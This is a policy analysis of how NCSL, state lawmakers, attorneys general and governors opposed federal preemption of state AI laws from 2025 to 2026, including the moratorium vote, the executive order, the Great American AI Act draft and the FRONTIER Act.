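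The Senate's version added a condition that tied states' money from BEAD, the federal program for expanding broadband, to their compliance with the moratorium. On June 24, NCSL's president, Wayne Harper, and its Executive Committee urged all senators to reject the provision, according to NCSL (2025). They called it misguided and asked Congress to work with state leaders "without coercion or federal overreach." Harper had been on the task force's early roster, but he was acting as NCSL's president.

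On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. NCSL later gave an award to ten senators who had opposed it.

### Who defeated it?

NCSL says its advocacy helped defeat the moratorium. It probably did, but NCSL was one of many opponents, and its May letter did not keep the provision out of the Senate's bill. State officials, privacy advocates and attorneys general also campaigned against the moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to drop it.

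Republican senators had the most direct effect. Their party held 53 of the 100 seats, so removing the moratorium required at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the provision. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, Cruz also voted to remove it. The 99–1 result therefore greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption.

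NCSL's best claim to influence is that it could speak to Republicans as a bipartisan group whose own president was a Republican. The governors could do the same, and they had more political weight. No senator is known to have said that NCSL's letter changed their vote.

In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a "clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose the moratorium. The vote clearly rejected that provision, but Republican leaders tried again within five months.

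### The defense bill and the executive order

According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), news broke on November 17, 2025, that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so supporters of preemption could hope that members would accept it to get the rest of the bill passed. On November 18, Trump endorsed a single federal standard.

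NCSL's president, Marcus Evans, and president-elect, Barry Usher, responded on November 20 with a joint statement opposing preemption by either legislation or executive action. In the statement, quoted in MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025), they said such attempts disregarded the bipartisan work already under way in the states and asked for "partnership, not preemption." The task force had no documented part in the statement, but its members made their visit to Capitol Hill the same month.

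Attorneys general also urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, in a bipartisan letter covered in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They cited scams, chatbots that endanger people's mental health, and inappropriate conversations with children. The signers came from 36 jurisdictions, including American Samoa and the District of Columbia, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*.

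Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from advocacy groups, credits state legislators, attorneys general and the public for this. The groups had their own reasons to describe the result as a popular revolt, and they did not single out NCSL. The task force's visit was well timed, but no evidence shows which members of Congress, if any, it persuaded.

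On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which is unrelated to NCSL's task force and has the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). NCSL and other groups representing state and local governments criticized the order in a joint reply. NCSL's task force had no documented role in the reply either, though its co-vice chair James Maroney spoke at NCSL's January webinar on the order.

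### The open letters

State lawmakers also sent Congress three large open letters, which were not NCSL letters. The policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the June 2025 and June 2026 letters.

- **June 2025:** 260 lawmakers from all 50 states opposed the ten-year moratorium. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an independent, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Representative Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Senator Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, were the lead authors.
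- **November 2025:** Nearly 300 lawmakers opposed adding preemption to the defense bill. They argued that it would stifle new policy ideas, according to Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation*.
- **June 2026:** 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act, the draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led this one, according to MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Only 51 of the signers had also signed in June 2025.

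It is uncertain whether task force members signed either 2025 letter. Maroney and Harper signed the 2026 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Several other signers had worked with NCSL on AI. Representative Paul Cutler of Utah had just co-sponsored the update to NCSL's AI directive, and Senators Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Katie Fry Hester of Maryland had spoken at task force meetings. All of them signed as individual lawmakers.

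Co-chairs Jacqui Irwin and Thomas Alexander, co-vice chair Giovanni Capriglione, and Evans and Usher did not sign the letter. (The Senator Alexander on the list is Ted Alexander of North Carolina.) The missing signatures do not mean that the five supported the draft, but they do mean the letter cannot count as the task force's response.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on June 4, 2026, to get comments before introducing a bill. Four other House members, two from each party, supported the release. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A House Democratic group on AI declined to support the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission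 on AI Discussion Draft* (2026)).

Neither NCSL nor the task force is known to have responded to the draft. The committee's July update to the AI directive kept NCSL's opposition to preemption.

The draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Development covers what a company does before releasing a model: setting training goals, training and adjusting the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and regulate what happens after release.

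Some commentators thought this would affect only a few state laws on catastrophic risks, in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would probably apply it more broadly, by looking at what a law does in practice. He compares this to a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The state said it was regulating sales, but the Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a chatbot law might apply to the company running the chatbot but be impossible to obey without retraining the model. Bullock thinks courts might strike down some child safety laws for this reason.

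Two of the laws he thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt came from the task force's leaders. They are Irwin's California law on training data and Capriglione's Texas law, which also bans developing AI to make child sexual abuse material. Both leaders therefore had a direct interest in defeating the draft, although neither signed the June letter.

### Would the draft satisfy NCSL?

The table compares the draft's main provisions, as Bullock describes them, with NCSL's 2026 directive.

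| Draft Act | NCSL's directive | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year ban on state laws regulating AI development | No preemption, and federal standards that states can build on | No |
| Exceptions for general laws and rules after release | Savings clauses that keep state laws in force | Partly |
| Companies publish safety plans and information about their most advanced models | Required reporting for models that pose major risks | Yes |
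| Licensed outside auditors regularly check how companies manage risks | Required tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Partly |
| Companies must report critical safety incidents | Voluntary reporting of a wider range of failures | Partly |
| Better access to data on AI and jobs | Better data on jobs that AI eliminates, creates or changes | Yes |
| AI education for teachers and students | Training for workers and students | Mostly |
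| Shared national resource for AI research | Responsible federal investment in research | Yes |

The draft is more detailed than the directive about who conducts audits, but it is weak on consequences. Companies would face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or provide records. It is unclear whether they would have to fix the problems an auditor found.

The draft meets many of NCSL's requests but not the central one. Its exceptions would protect a state law against using biased hiring software, for example, but probably not a law on how developers train that software. NCSL could support most of the draft if Congress removed the ban or replaced it with minimum standards that states could exceed.

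### A narrower bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It keeps the draft's approach to catastrophic risks but preempts much less. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the text, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all related to catastrophic risk:

- What developers disclose about these risks and how they manage them.
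- Outside audits of their safety work.
- Reports of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

The bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Irwin's and Capriglione's laws would probably survive, because they mainly concern other subjects. States could also keep their laws protecting children and rules for governments' own use of AI.

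States could help enforce Congress's rules instead of their own, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A state attorney general would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing, and the state's case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violation.

The bill restricts states more than it first appears to. Its preemption has no end date, whereas the draft's would have lasted three years. It also covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Congress would require safety plans only from the larger of these developers, and states could not require them from smaller companies.

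The July version would therefore still conflict with NCSL's directive. On November 19 Trahan came close to NCSL's position by calling instead for "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the bill.

### The case for preemption

The task force is not known to have published a reply to the arguments for preemption, so the replies below come from NCSL and from the June 2026 letter that Maroney signed.

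**Different state rules are expensive.** Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She said it would slow American companies competing with China and do little for consumers. A company that sells the same hiring software in every state may have to meet several definitions of AI and several sets of reporting rules. NCSL cited 550 bills in a year to show that states were active, but the figure also supports Houchin's argument.

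The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, where Congress has come closest to agreement. Bullock found the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. A company that met one state's rules would have much less work to meet the other two. A uniform law would still save some effort, but there is little sign of a costly conflict among the three states' rules.

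Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI crosses state lines. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50." This is their strongest argument about training. A company is unlikely to train a separate version of its largest model for each state, so a California rule can change what Texans use, even though Texans can't vote in California.

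The argument for preemption is weaker for state laws about how people use AI. A state can regulate a landlord's software or a school's chatbot without deciding how a company trains models for everyone else. The signers of the June letter feared that the draft would still threaten these laws, because the tech industry would use its broad wording to challenge them in court. Bullock's analysis suggests that this fear is reasonable.

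Bullock makes the best case that only the federal government has the capacity to regulate AI, though he opposes the draft as written. Illinois requires outside audits, but AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Auditors could compete to be the least demanding. The draft would let a federal agency license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. In California, xAI can comply with the state's transparency law by publishing only a cursory safety plan. Federal officials could set a minimum standard for such plans.

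This is a strong argument for a federal law, but not for preemption. Congress could build up a federal agency and let states keep stricter rules. A federal law may not pass without preemption, since Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. An administration also might not use its new powers, and states would then be unable to fill the gap.

The states' main reply is that they can act faster, and there is good evidence for it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June 2026, six months after Trump's order, states were passing more AI regulations despite his warnings. The letter's signers also pointed to social media, where they thought a lack of rules had left families vulnerable. A three-year freeze would be a long time in AI, and Bullock worries most that it would block laws states have not yet thought of.

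The signers overstated their case when they said the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace" them. The draft does include a framework for the risks of the most advanced models. Their complaint is fairer for state laws on copyright, discrimination and privacy in AI development. Their argument that states are "laboratories of democracy" also works better for hiring software than for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because people everywhere could suffer if one state's experiment in regulating such a model failed.

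### Where preemption stands

In early December 2026, states could still pass and enforce their own AI laws, subject to challenges in court. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Even without a new law, the administration has put pressure on states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct pressure on Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah. Harper and Cutler, both Utah Republicans, still signed the June letter. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.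 The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

Colorado shows that a state can weaken its AI law before a court rules on it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have contributed, although Colorado businesses had also wanted changes.

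Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That improves the chances of a federal floor, but Trump could veto one. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, had already concluded in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

A floor would also leave NCSL with the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective." If a state required companies to report incidents sooner than Congress did but covered fewer kinds of incidents, the state might consider its law stronger, while a company could argue in court that it was weaker and that federal law had displaced it.
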